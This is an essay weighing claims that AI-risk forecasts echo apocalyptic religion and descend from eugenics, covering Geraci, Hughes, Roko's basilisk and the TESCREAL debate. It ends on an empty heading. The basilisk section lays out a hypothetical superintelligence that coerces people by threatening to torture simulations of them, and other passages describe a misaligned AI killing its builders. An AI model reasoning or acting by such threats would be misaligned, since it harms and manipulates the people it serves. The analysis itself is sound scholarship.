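Aella identified rationalists by their survey answers rather than by the labels they chose for themselves. She let people submit more than 1,000 survey questions and looked for answers that tended to go together. One cluster looked like rationalism, and its strongest marker was liking Less Wrong, followed by liking Alexander's blog. In *Rationalists Are Probably Less Kinky* (October 2026), Aella reports that more than 2,000 people have now taken the resulting test. High scorers were much more likely to see AI as an existential threat, far more interested in immortality, and less drawn to conspiracy theories. She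 warns that her website is popular with her friends and with "internet weirdos", so the results show how its rationalist users differ from its other users, and may not hold elsewhere. Her method also counts someone who loves the blogs but has never met a member, and could miss a MIRI employee who is tired of the blogs.

A statement about "what rationalists believe" can be true of Yudkowsky but false of most people on his website, and it can be meaningless for the thousands who read Alexander casually. Early in 2026 Harper's wrote that rationalists think people must abandon all existing ways of acquiring knowledge and start from scratch. Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* that the magazine's fact-checker had asked him about this claim and that he had emphatically denied it. He also objected that the article called his dinner guests "acolytes" when they were his friends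 and, in one case, his wife.

But Alexander has misjudged his own readers too. Many commenters on his posts about crime call for harsher punishment, and he assumed most of his audience agreed. When he asked them in 2025, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less for someone caught for the tenth time.

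## The view that AI forecasts repeat Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College in Illinois, is the scholar best known for comparing AI forecasts with religion. He based his argument on the popular books of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, and was not writing about the rationalist community. Moravec, a roboticist, told the Extropians' first conference that robots would replace people. Other critics have since extended the comparison to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose forecasts are rather different from Kurzweil's and Moravec's.

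### Alienation, a new world and new bodies

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in Moravec and Kurzweil, who expect evolution and technical progress, rather than the biblical God, to bring about the new world. Geraci developed the argument in a 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, for which he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life.

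Jews and Christians wrote the ancient apocalyptic texts under Greek and Roman rule, between the second century BCE and the first century CE. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an excerpt from a later book by Geraci, quotes the lament of the righteous in 1 Enoch that they have become "the food of the sinners". Geraci also lists 4 Ezra, whose writer grieves over the Roman destruction of Jerusalem in 70 CE. Moravec and Kurzweil complain about the body, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thinking. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) quotes Moravec's opinion that the worst thing about death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". In Geraci's reading, the ancient writers divided the universe into good and evil, while the roboticists divide it into mind and body and think that the body is winning.

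The next parallel is the new world. In the Book of Revelation, John sees a new heaven and a new earth where nobody dies. Moravec expects robots to provide so well for people that they can return to a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden. Moravec then expects machine minds to spread through space and turn matter into thought, which he calls the "Mind Fire". Kurzweil speaks of the universe "waking up". Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that Revelation also has two stages, since Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. This two-stage sequence is the most specific of Geraci's parallels, so it is the hardest to explain as chance.

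Paul told the Christians of Corinth that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, and that the dead would rise in bodies that do not decay. In 2 Baruch, the righteous take on the splendour of angels. Moravec proposed copying a person's mind into a robot, and Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Both think powerful enough computers could bring back the dead by simulating them so exactly that the copy would count as the same person. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's papers for this purpose.

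The parallel is weaker on bodies than it first appears. Paul wanted a better body, and Geraci notes that most apocalyptic believers object to sinful bodies rather than to bodies in general, whereas the minds Moravec predicts eventually have no bodies at all. The grievances also differ. The anger in 1 Enoch is about who held power, while the AI forecasts object to limits that everyone shares, such as forgetting. "Alienation" also applies to many people. A cancer researcher, for example, thinks that the body fails us too soon and hopes for a world where it doesn't. Geraci's case therefore depends on finding all the features together.

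### Inheritance or a common wish

Geraci also thinks Moravec and Kurzweil write this way because Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas pervade Western culture. He compares the West with Japan, where, in the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests performed rites when new machines arrived and workers brought flowers. When Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton in 1928 for celebrations of the emperor's accession, some people prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, as everything does. A Japanese engineer could therefore see a robot as a companion in this world, rather than as a way to reach another.

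This is good evidence that other stories about robots are possible, but weaker evidence that Christianity produced the American one, because Japan and America differ in much besides religion. Some Western writers also depart from the American story. Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist, wants people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

James Hughes, the transhumanist sociologist who wrote about the Extropians, gives a reason to doubt that these hopes had to come from Revelation. His chapter on millennial thinking appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), so Bostrom helped publish one of the more careful comparisons between his own field and religion. Hughes describes Buddhist scriptures about Maitreya, the Buddha to come, in which people build a new civilization after a terrible war. They live for thousands of years and marry at 500, the weather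 is always pleasant, and trees in the public squares grant wishes. Belief in this future inspired uprisings in China.

Buddhists in Asia imagined very long lives and endless plenty after a catastrophe, and Hughes thinks the impulse to imagine such things is common to all cultures. An engineer in Pittsburgh might therefore imagine them without borrowing from the apostle Paul. In Hughes's view, AI forecasts do resemble Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief, but the resemblance is poor evidence that they derive from it. Yudkowsky's idea of the Singularity has a documented source in a book by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

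### The features applied to three futurists

The first three rows of this table list Geraci's features. The other three are also part of the ancient story, in which God has already settled the outcome, will act soon, and will separate the good from the wicked.

| Feature | Kurzweil | Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation from the present | Strong: bodies are slow, forgetful and mortal | Partial: ageing is like a fatal illness | Partial: death is intolerable and human reasoning is faulty |
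| A heavenly new world | Expected | Possible, if humanity avoids permanent ruin | Possible, if somebody solves alignment first |
| New bodies | Expected, by merging with machines | Possible, including life as a simulation | Possible, but no protection from the danger |
| An imminent break | 2029 and 2045 | Perhaps soon, with no fixed date | Soon, with no fixed date |
| Assured victory | Very nearly | No | No: disaster is the default |
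| Judgement of the good and the wicked | No | No | No |

The forecasts most closely match apocalyptic belief on uploading and the sudden break in history. All three men take both ideas seriously, but their arguments don't all depend on them. If a mind could never be copied or joined to a computer, most of what Kurzweil promises would be impossible. Bostrom would lose much less, because he estimated the value of the distant future with both simulated and biological people and reached the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's warning would not change, since a superintelligence could kill people whether or not they can be uploaded.

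Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that most people who forecast electronic immortality date it within their own expected lifetimes, and suspected wishful thinking. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity, so he will live to see it only if medicine improves about as fast as he predicts. Wishful thinking doesn't explain Yudkowsky's forecast, because he expects to die young.

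The bottom two rows count most against the comparison. In the ancient texts, God has decided the outcome and the believer's task is to endure. Kurzweil is almost as confident. He admits that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity, but insists that progress has continued along its curve through wars, plagues and depressions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky see no guarantee that things will turn out well. In Revelation, God also judges the dead by what they have done and throws the condemned into a lake of fire, whereas none of the three futurists expects AI to sort people by merit. In Yudkowsky's forecast, the machine kills its builders and the people who warned about it on the same day.

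### An end with nothing after it

In 2025 Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature in Naples, told the Associated Press that in the ancient world "apocalyptic is not negative". The Greek word means a revelation, and God's revelation was good news for people in trouble. Geraci agrees that apocalyptic believers are fundamentally optimists. He thinks that films in which the world simply ends should be called "eschatological", because no new age follows. By that standard Kurzweil is apocalyptic, but Yudkowsky's main forecast is not.

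Hughes reverses Geraci's usage, calling the hopeful version utopianism and reserving "apocalypticism" for the expectation of cataclysm. By his definition, Yudkowsky would count as apocalyptic. Although the two disagree about the label, Hughes's history supports Geraci's argument. Hughes found very few movements that expected an absolute end. Even in the Norse Ragnarök, where gods and humans lose the last battle, a new earth and sun appear and the few survivors live in peace. Belief in an end with no redemption became popular only in more secular times, and the list of ways it might happen has grown since the invention of nuclear weapons.

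The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, who has worked at Cambridge's centre for existential risk, distinguishes apocalypse from extinction more sharply. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he argues that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction ends it for good, leaving a universe with nobody to care about it. He writes that "extinction heralds only the ending of sense." If apocalyptic hope spread because it comforted the oppressed, that does not explain why people believe a forecast that offers no comfort. A critic would need to identify another motive, perhaps the satisfaction of being among the few who know.

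Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, nevertheless applies the old pattern to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The essay, which the Social Science Research Council published in February, divides the millenarian story into six stages:

1. a corrupt present,
2. a prophecy,
3. a time of trials,
4. a moment when humanity may perish,
5. a rescue from above or by superior knowledge, and
6. utopia.

In the AI version, people lose their jobs, a misaligned machine threatens everyone, and the researcher who solves alignment plays the saviour.

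No single person holds this whole creed. Thelot takes the prophecy from optimists such as Kurzweil and the danger from pessimists such as Yudkowsky, who now says that no researcher can save us in time and that the companies must stop. Thelot also writes that in both stories paradise cannot come without the cataclysm, but Yudkowsky thinks the cataclysm would make paradise impossible. Thelot's secular example of the fifth stage is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Because the scheme also fits asteroid defence, it cannot distinguish religious belief from an ordinary warning and remedy.

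Yudkowsky resembles the prophet Jonah more than the apocalyptic writer John of Patmos. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, but they repented and the city was spared. The philosopher Martin Buber thought the main difference between prophets and apocalyptic writers was that prophets speak to people who can still change course, while apocalyptic writers describe a future that is already fixed. MIRI's campaign for a treaty would make no sense if the future were fixed. Warning people so that they can avert a disaster is still a likeness to religion, but a public health officer who warns of an epidemic does the same.

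Moynihan finds another parallel in how people imagine the AI itself, rather than in the apocalyptic story. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham worried that earlier thinkers had limited God's freedom. They distinguished what God has chosen to do from everything he could do, including things that look immoral to us. This left them with a being of unlimited power and no obligation to share human values. Moynihan compares their distinction with the one researchers draw between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. The God they described resembles Bostrom's paperclip maker more than anything in Revelation does. But Moynihan treats the resemblance as a reason to watch for distortions in how people frame AI risk, and says the risk may be real.

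### Roko's basilisk

One idea from Less Wrong does contain a last judgement. In July 2010 a member called Roko posted an argument that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known they could help create it and had not done enough. The name "basilisk" came later, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone will eventually build a superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible.
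2. Every day before it exists, people die whom it could have saved, so it would want people in the past to have hurried.
3. It cannot reach back in time, but people in the past can think about what it will do. If they expect it to punish those who held back, they have a reason to help.
4. The machine therefore has a reason to be the kind of machine that punishes, because only then is their expectation correct.
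5. It can punish even the dead, by running an exact simulation of them. Someone who believes that a perfect copy of you is you has to take this as a threat to himself.
6. The threat can influence only people who have thought of it, so anyone who reads the argument is now in danger.

The fourth step borrows from Newcomb's problem, except that here the human predicts the machine, and the machine is supposed to honour the prediction.

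Yudkowsky replied about four hours after the post, and Singler (2016) reproduces his reply in *dont read this post*. He wrote that the original had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", banned all further discussion, and closed with "KILLTHREAD", a command from the old SL4 list. The ban lasted for more than five years and made the argument famous, because people were curious about an idea that a forum of self-declared rationalists had forbidden. In 2014 Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Yudkowsky said that year that he had never believed the argument, and had deleted it because he thought it wrong to spread an idea that might hurt people and could not help them.

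*Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, asks whether the basilisk is just Pascal's wager "for the Soylent set", a reference to a meal-replacement drink popular with programmers. In both arguments, a small sacrifice now is worth making to avoid a vast punishment later, even for someone who doubts the story. But Pascal's unbeliever is at risk whether or not he has heard the wager, while the basilisk spares people who have never heard of it, so telling a friend about it would expose them to the threat.

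The usual reply to Pascal's wager also applies here. One machine might punish people who did not help, but another might punish people who did, perhaps because a rival group built it or because it despises those who give in to threats. If the punishments are equally bad, helping makes you safer only if the first machine is more likely than the second, and nobody can measure either probability.

Someone who accepts the unusual decision theory, as many on Less Wrong do, has better replies. Newcomb's predictor is nearly always right about you, but Roko's victim would have to be right about the inner workings of a mind far beyond his own that nobody has yet designed. If he can't tell a machine that will punish from one that won't, the machine gains nothing by actually punishing, and torturing simulations takes computing power it could use for something else. Under the same theory, people should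 also choose their policy with the machine's prediction in mind. If you are the kind of person who never gives in to blackmail, a machine that understands you can predict that threatening you is pointless. And a machine built to do as much good as possible would have to count the suffering of the people it tortured.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, treats the basilisk episode as "implicit religion", meaning secular belief and behaviour that work in some ways like religion. In her conference abstract and the article that followed, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, she deliberately sets aside the argument's logic and examines how a forum that prides itself on being secular reacted when one of its own arguments began to sound like theology. She reports that members dismiss the basilisk as badly flawed or as a way to squeeze out donations, so it is a poor guide to what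 they believe. She finds better evidence in the distress and the long ban, which show that the argument frightened at least a few readers as a threat of hell would.

Singler's abstract also describes the Singularity as a being that would punish people "according to its intrinsic utilitarian principles". In the Less Wrong tradition the word usually means an event, so a reader who takes it for the name of a god will find more religion on the site than its members put there.

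### Hughes's four errors

Hughes thinks a forecast can fit a millennial pattern and still be right. He argues that people who consider enormous dangers will fall into such patterns, so they should learn to recognize the mistakes that go with them. He lists four: expecting paradise too readily, expecting doom too readily, believing that nothing anyone does can matter, and believing that one person or project has a unique mission to save the world. He adds that any of these attitudes can sometimes be correct. For example, fear of annihilation was reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

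Kurzweil can be accused of optimism and fatalism. Yudkowsky's critics would accuse him of the second error, but the fourth better describes his early career, when a handful of people in a small institute planned to build the machine that would settle humanity's future. Hughes thought all four errors led people to neglect ordinary politics. MIRI has since moved much closer to his recommendation that governments agree on and enforce rules for a whole field of technology.

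Hughes's chapter also describes a case in which dread did some good. In the late 1990s programmers warned that old software, which stored years as two digits, would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Some Christians took this as a sign of the end, and some secular survivalists bought generators and guns. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. Many analysts credit the repairs, though people still dispute whether they were worth the price. By contrast, he thinks that apocalyptic fear of bioterrorism after the attacks of September 2001 drew American money away from natural epidemics, which were more likely and deadlier.

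### "The rapture of the nerds"

Many American evangelicals expect Christ to lift true believers off the earth before the worst of the last days, an event they call the Rapture. The joke that the Singularity is a rapture for nerds dates from at least 1998, when Ken MacLeod used a version of it in his novel *The Cassini Division*. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross titled their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*.

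Some futurist forecasts do resemble apocalyptic belief. Hughes describes a story in which people with the foresight to adopt life extension early survive until they can upload their minds, while everyone else is "left behind". Moravec wrote that a being that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and he included humans who linger too long on earth. Kurzweil jokes about the resemblance in *The Singularity Is Near*, which has a picture of him holding a sign with the book's title on it, like a street preacher. According to Hughes, most believers in the Singularity react more angrily to the comparison and insist that they are only extrapolating from evidence.

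Rationalists dispute the comparison part by part, and some of their replies are better than others.

AI forecasts don't involve a god. People will build the machine from chips and electricity, and anyone can check the trends. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, concedes that charts of progress are "at least more promising" than a vision in the night, though he doubts that the curves can continue. He would add that an unstoppable law of progress plays much the same role as a god. That is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who thinks that governments could stop the process if they chose.

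People can affect how AI turns out, since researchers can work on alignment and voters can demand a treaty. This distinguishes AI forecasts from the Rapture, which believers think nobody can hasten or prevent, but not from all Christian beliefs about the end times. Hughes describes postmillennialists, who think that people must build the kingdom of God on earth by their own efforts. That belief inspired campaigns against slavery and alcohol.

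*There is no elect.* Yudkowsky holds that belief saves nobody from a superintelligence, and this is the best reply on the list. The further claim, that everyone benefits if things go well, is a hope. Thelot asks who would be "saved by the machine" when its designers are mostly rich Western men, and Ali, in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, objects that Geraci himself overlooked how race is bound up with these stories. Money and an early start would matter a good deal in Kurzweil's future, as they already do for anyone who wants to be cryonically preserved.

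The argument that nobody would invent this belief for comfort holds for people who expect extinction, but not for the Extropians or for Yudkowsky in 1996. The joke fits people who look forward to the Singularity, as he did then.

### Prophets, gospels and the Antichrist

People on every side of the argument about AI now use religious language, often about their opponents. AP (2025) collected several examples. Geoffrey Hinton, who warns about the dangers of AI, said that it "really is godlike". Sam Altman, whose company sells AI, has called it a "magic intelligence in the sky". Critics describe the AI safety campaign as a religion, and the campaign makes the same charge against the companies building AI. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigned for a pause in 2023, compared the heads of the four big American AI companies to prophets with rival versions of the gospel. He accused some companies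 of a "pseudoreligious pursuit" of an alternative God, and thought the scientific case for the merger with machines that Kurzweil predicts was no stronger than the case for an afterlife.

Kurzweil has come closest to accepting the charge. Asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually answered "Yes", explaining that his expectations about technology shape his sense of purpose. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, recalls a similar thought from his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi who liked to say that there was no God but that he had never ruled out a future one.

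Geraci told the AP that the language had hardly changed since he began studying it, but "what was once very weird is kind of everywhere". One reason he gave is that Altman now has a financial incentive to say that human-level AI is close, whereas twenty years ago nobody made much money from such promises. Geraci also thinks that human beings are "deeply, profoundly, inherently religious", so people who give up church look for transcendence elsewhere. The financial reason is easier to test, since one can compare what executives say with what their companies need to raise. But it fits MIRI poorly, because MIRI asks governments to close the industry down. If everyone is inherently religious, as the second reason assumes, then finding religion among AI researchers does not distinguish them from other people.

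Peter Thiel, who co-founded the Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, has gone furthest in connecting AI to Christian prophecy. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who rules before Christ returns. According to newspapers that obtained recordings, Thiel thinks an Antichrist of this century would be somebody who wants to stop science, and he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. A shorter AP article, published before the lectures, reported Thiel's argument that AI could help bring about the Antichrist. In the lectures, he saw the danger mainly in the people who want to stop AI.

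Thiel reasons that a frightened public will accept a world government that promises "peace and safety," a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, and that no one will be able to escape it. He is a Christian and means the theology seriously. But the political part of his argument does not depend on belief in the Antichrist, since secular critics of MIRI's treaty also fear tyranny.

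## The view that the ideas descend from eugenics and earlier utopias

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres trace the futurists' ideas to eugenics as well as to religion. Gebru studies discrimination by AI systems and left Google after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres spent about a decade among longtermists before turning against them. In a 2024 paper in the online journal First Monday, they argue that companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in large part because of beliefs that grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

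### Seven names for one movement

The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres recalls that to mention Bostrom in their draft, they kept having to explain that he was a transhumanist, had been an Extropian, expected the singularity, knew the leading cosmist, worked alongside effective altruists and had helped to found longtermism. The cosmist is Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who hopes that uploaded minds will leave Earth and eventually re-engineer space and time.

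In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes how the seven ideologies fit together. Transhumanism is the "backbone", and extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are versions of it. Rationalism grew up around a former Extropian's website and aims to make people clever enough to build the promised future. Effective altruism applies similar calculations to ethics, and longtermism provides a reason to put this future first. Torres compares the seven to towns that have spread until nobody can find the borders between them.

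*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes the First Monday paper's reasons for treating the seven movements as one. They share roots and many members, and they expect AGI to bring either utopia or doom. According to Gebru and Torres, the prejudices of the old eugenicists persist among them, above all the habit of ranking people by intelligence. And a small group of current and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz, has put tens of billions of dollars into the movements and their projects.

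This account helps explain why people who feared AGI helped to found and fund the companies building it. Someone who thinks that only AGI can bring about a future with trillions of happy people will also see never building it as a disaster, and so will try to build it safely. Torres points out that even Yudkowsky thinks partly in these terms. When someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that if enough survived to rebuild, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

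Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because testing a product means checking it against a specific job. They recommend building AI for well-defined tasks instead. That advice could be right even if AI research had no connection to eugenics.

### Julian Huxley's word

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton, who wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people he considered unfit to have fewer. This method takes generations. The second wave came with genetic engineering, which promised to improve people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as part of it.

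The biologist Julian Huxley connects eugenics and transhumanism because he promoted both. University of Fribourg historical notes describe him as a promoter of eugenics even after the Second World War, and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He also popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 book. Globaia, which has published a digest of the First Monday paper, says he developed transhumanism while he was president, but the book came out two years before he took office. This error does little to weaken the connection, because Huxley had supported eugenics since before the war.

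The evidence for the next step, from Huxley to the Extropians, is thinner. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) credits Huxley with the word "transhumanism" and Max More with the first definition of its modern sense, but gives no sign that More took anything from Huxley. The Extropians also hoped to become something other than human, whereas Huxley wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

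Bostrom's history also helps his critics by not mentioning the Eugenics Society when it introduces Huxley. It recounts the forced sterilization of some 64,000 Americans under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963, and the mass murders that the Nazis committed in the name of eugenics. Soon afterwards it describes Huxley as a distinguished biologist, the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund. Readers could easily conclude that transhumanism began after eugenics had collapsed and had nothing to do with it.

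The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane is a better-documented link. In his 1923 essay *Daedalus*, he predicted that people would control their own genetics to become taller, healthier and cleverer, and would grow babies in artificial wombs. Bostrom treats the essay as the start of a chain of writing about the future, so transhumanists acknowledge one ancestor who wanted to improve human heredity. They also claim some from before Galton. In the 1790s the Marquis de Condorcet wondered whether medicine could keep lengthening life without any fixed limit, and Benjamin Franklin wished he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira and revived a century later. Eugenics is one source of transhumanism, but Gebru and Torres have not shown that it is the main one.

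### What counts as eugenics

Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", a term bioethicists use when parents and patients, rather than the state, make the choices. Bostrom's history describes an example from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. A couple having fertility treatment must choose between two embryos that are identical, except that one has a gene that makes asthma more likely. Savulescu thinks the couple ought to choose the embryo without the gene, and that others may try to persuade them but not force them.

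This couple is practising eugenics if the word means any deliberate attempt to improve heredity, but not if it means a government deciding who may have children. Bostrom condemns the racist and coercive programmes of the last century. Torres replies that a liberal programme would end up restricting freedom in practice. That could happen if, for instance, insurers refused to cover children whose parents had declined a test. But the prediction needs its own evidence, because calling both practices "eugenics" doesn't show that one leads to the other.

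In a 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the possible threats to humanity's future. He suggested that if less intellectually able people kept having more children, we might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Galton's followers, the early eugenicists, had the same fear. But Bostrom gave the idea little weight, saying that measured IQ had been rising and that evolution works too slowly for this to matter before new technology overtakes it. In *Superintelligence* he sets aside a large-scale breeding programme as slow and morally and politically fraught, and gives more space to choosing among embryos.

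Gebru and Torres go further and read the wish to build AGI as a eugenic ideal in itself, because it aims at a superior being. But this aim only resembles eugenics, since a company that trains a neural network doesn't decide who has children.

### Bostrom's email and the quarrels over IQ

In August 1996 Bostrom, then 23, posted a message about blunt speech to the Extropian mailing list. His example was the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites". He said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and went on to use a racial slur. Torres later found the message in the list's archive.

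In January 2023, Bostrom published an apology in which he completely repudiated the email and said it did not represent his views, then or now. He also said that unequal education, nutrition and health care can cause differences in ability, that he would leave the question of genetic differences between groups to others, and that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word. In Truthdig, Torres complains that Bostrom apologized for the slur without withdrawing the claim about race and intelligence. This is too harsh about the email, since Bostrom disowned all of it, but fair about the claim, which he never said was false. Bostrom also complained on his website of "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitoes" distracting him from what was important. Torres takes this to mean the activists who had objected.

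Others on the list also wrote about race in this way. Globaia reports that Gebru and Torres cite other messages from 1996 in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. They also cite members who worried that the media would brand transhumanists as "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". Racist ideas therefore circulated where the movement was forming, but the messages don't show that the movement's other ideas came from racism. Someone can want to live for a thousand years, or fear a superintelligence, without holding any belief about differences between races.

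The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words, and members argued at length over whether his apology was honest or evasive. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the centre had itself tested a system for scoring people in which candidates would lose points for an IQ of 100 and could earn them only for an IQ above 120. People who worked on poverty or climate change also scored low. This is better evidence of a fixation on IQ than an old email, since an organization designed the system and tried it out, but it is weaker evidence of descent from eugenics, because schools, armies and employers have used intelligence tests for a century without belonging to any of these movements.

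Members disagree about heredity too. Some defend letting parents select embryos for intelligence, and a few are happy to call this liberal eugenics. Others think the subject attracts racists and drives good people away.

### Whether these beliefs drive the race to AGI

Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but thinks the TESCREAL beliefs are "no less integral" to the race. Jaiswal reports that the paper also includes the qualification that many people who work on AGI neither hold these views nor realize how close they are to people who do.

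Gebru considers Goertzel the most direct link. He helped popularize the term AGI with a book he co-edited in 2007, and he wanted "transhuman AGI" that would go beyond humanity. But Gebru also says in Truthdig that he "wasn't super influential" in her part of the field, which makes it doubtful that he set its goals. Shane Legg is a more important connection. He had worked for Goertzel, suggested the term AGI to him, and later co-founded DeepMind.

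The beliefs explain why the companies were founded better than they explain what the companies do now. When DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, nobody was making much money from anything like AGI, so the founders and early investors must have cared about something besides next year's sales. Today there is an enormous amount of money in AI. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, points out that SpaceX, with a market value of more than $2 trillion, relied heavily on the promise of AGI when it sold shares to the public in June. An executive who only wants to sell shares will say the same things about AGI as one who believes in it. Once one company makes money from powerful AI, its rivals have a reason to compete even if they have no interest in posthumans.

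The table grades the main links in the argument.

| Claimed link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Eugenics to Huxley's transhumanism | The same man promoted both | Strong |
| Huxley to the Extropians | A shared word | Weak |
| Eugenics to the study of existential risk | Bostrom's 2002 passage on "dysgenic pressures" | Clear, but minor |
| Extropians to Less Wrong | Shared people, in public archives | Strong |
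| Less Wrong to effective altruism | Shared people, causes and donors, but separate beginnings | Moderate |
| These movements to the AI companies | Founders, staff and investors | Strong for the early years, weaker for today's race |
| Eugenics to the goal of AGI | Likeness only | Weak |

The claim that the ideas descend from eugenics is only as strong as the evidence linking Galton to the Extropians, which consists of Huxley's word "transhumanism", Haldane's essay and a general resemblance. The later path, from the Extropians to the AI companies, is well documented.

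### Brennan's objection

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan concedes a good deal to the critics, including that an outsider needs a name for what opposing futurists share. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are letting the sick die. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

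Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as though they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Brennan also calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism, which would leave the bundle with six parts. Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. That definition would include Elon Musk, but also a nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and enjoys reading Less Wrong.

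The label is also little help in predicting what a person will do. Andreessen wants to build AGI quickly, and he once put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Yudkowsky wants to stop everyone from building it, and Torres calls him a TESCREAList too. If the theory fits both men equally well, neither man's behaviour is evidence for it.

Critics answer that accelerationists and effective altruists want the same future, even though they disagree about the odds of disaster. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's view that the two camps have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true of their most ambitious writers. But the odds of disaster matter a great deal in deciding whether to allow a technology, so people who want the same future may still disagree about that decision.

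Torres argues that people who value a distant paradise this highly might sacrifice almost anyone for it. Brennan replies that what the movements actually do is ordinary, such as raising money, advising governments and coaching people to talk to journalists. Brennan also thinks much of the quarrel is about facts. Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. If that were the greatest danger we faced, Brennan says, a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think AI is more dangerous, and Torres would have to show that they are wrong about AI.

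Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation and for ending economic growth. Brennan also asks what would happen under these proposals to premature babies who need machines to breathe. The question is fair, but the answer has no bearing on where transhumanism came from.

### The charge of conspiracy thinking

James Hughes, the sociologist who wanted transhumanism to move to the left, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym in 2023, before the First Monday paper came out. They share some of the critics' objections to these philosophies and to the technology elite. But they argue that the critics link futurists, racists and right-wing billionaires as a conspiracy theory would, and ignore each philosophy's progressive wing. Hughes is an example, since he argues that governments should regulate enhancement technologies and make them available to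 everyone. He also helped run the World Transhumanist Association, so he is defending his own movement. He and Sennesh were still disputing the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

"Conspiracy" is the wrong word for most of what Gebru and Torres describe. The shared offices, mailing lists and donations are on the public record, and Gebru and Torres can explain them without a secret plan. Hughes and Sennesh have a stronger case when they object that the movement's left wing is missing from the account. A history of transhumanism that includes Thiel but leaves out its social democrats makes the movement look more uniform than it is.

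*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, applies the critics' method to the critics themselves. It traces their talk of millenarianism to Christian arguments about determinism and the end times in the early and middle twentieth century, which later influenced parts of the left. Many ideas can be traced to an embarrassing source if someone looks for one. Gebru and Torres can answer that they claim more than ancestry, because they think the old prejudices persist. To support that claim they need evidence about people today, such as the IQ scoring system, because Huxley's career doesn't show what people believe now.

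### How writers used the term in 2025 and 2026

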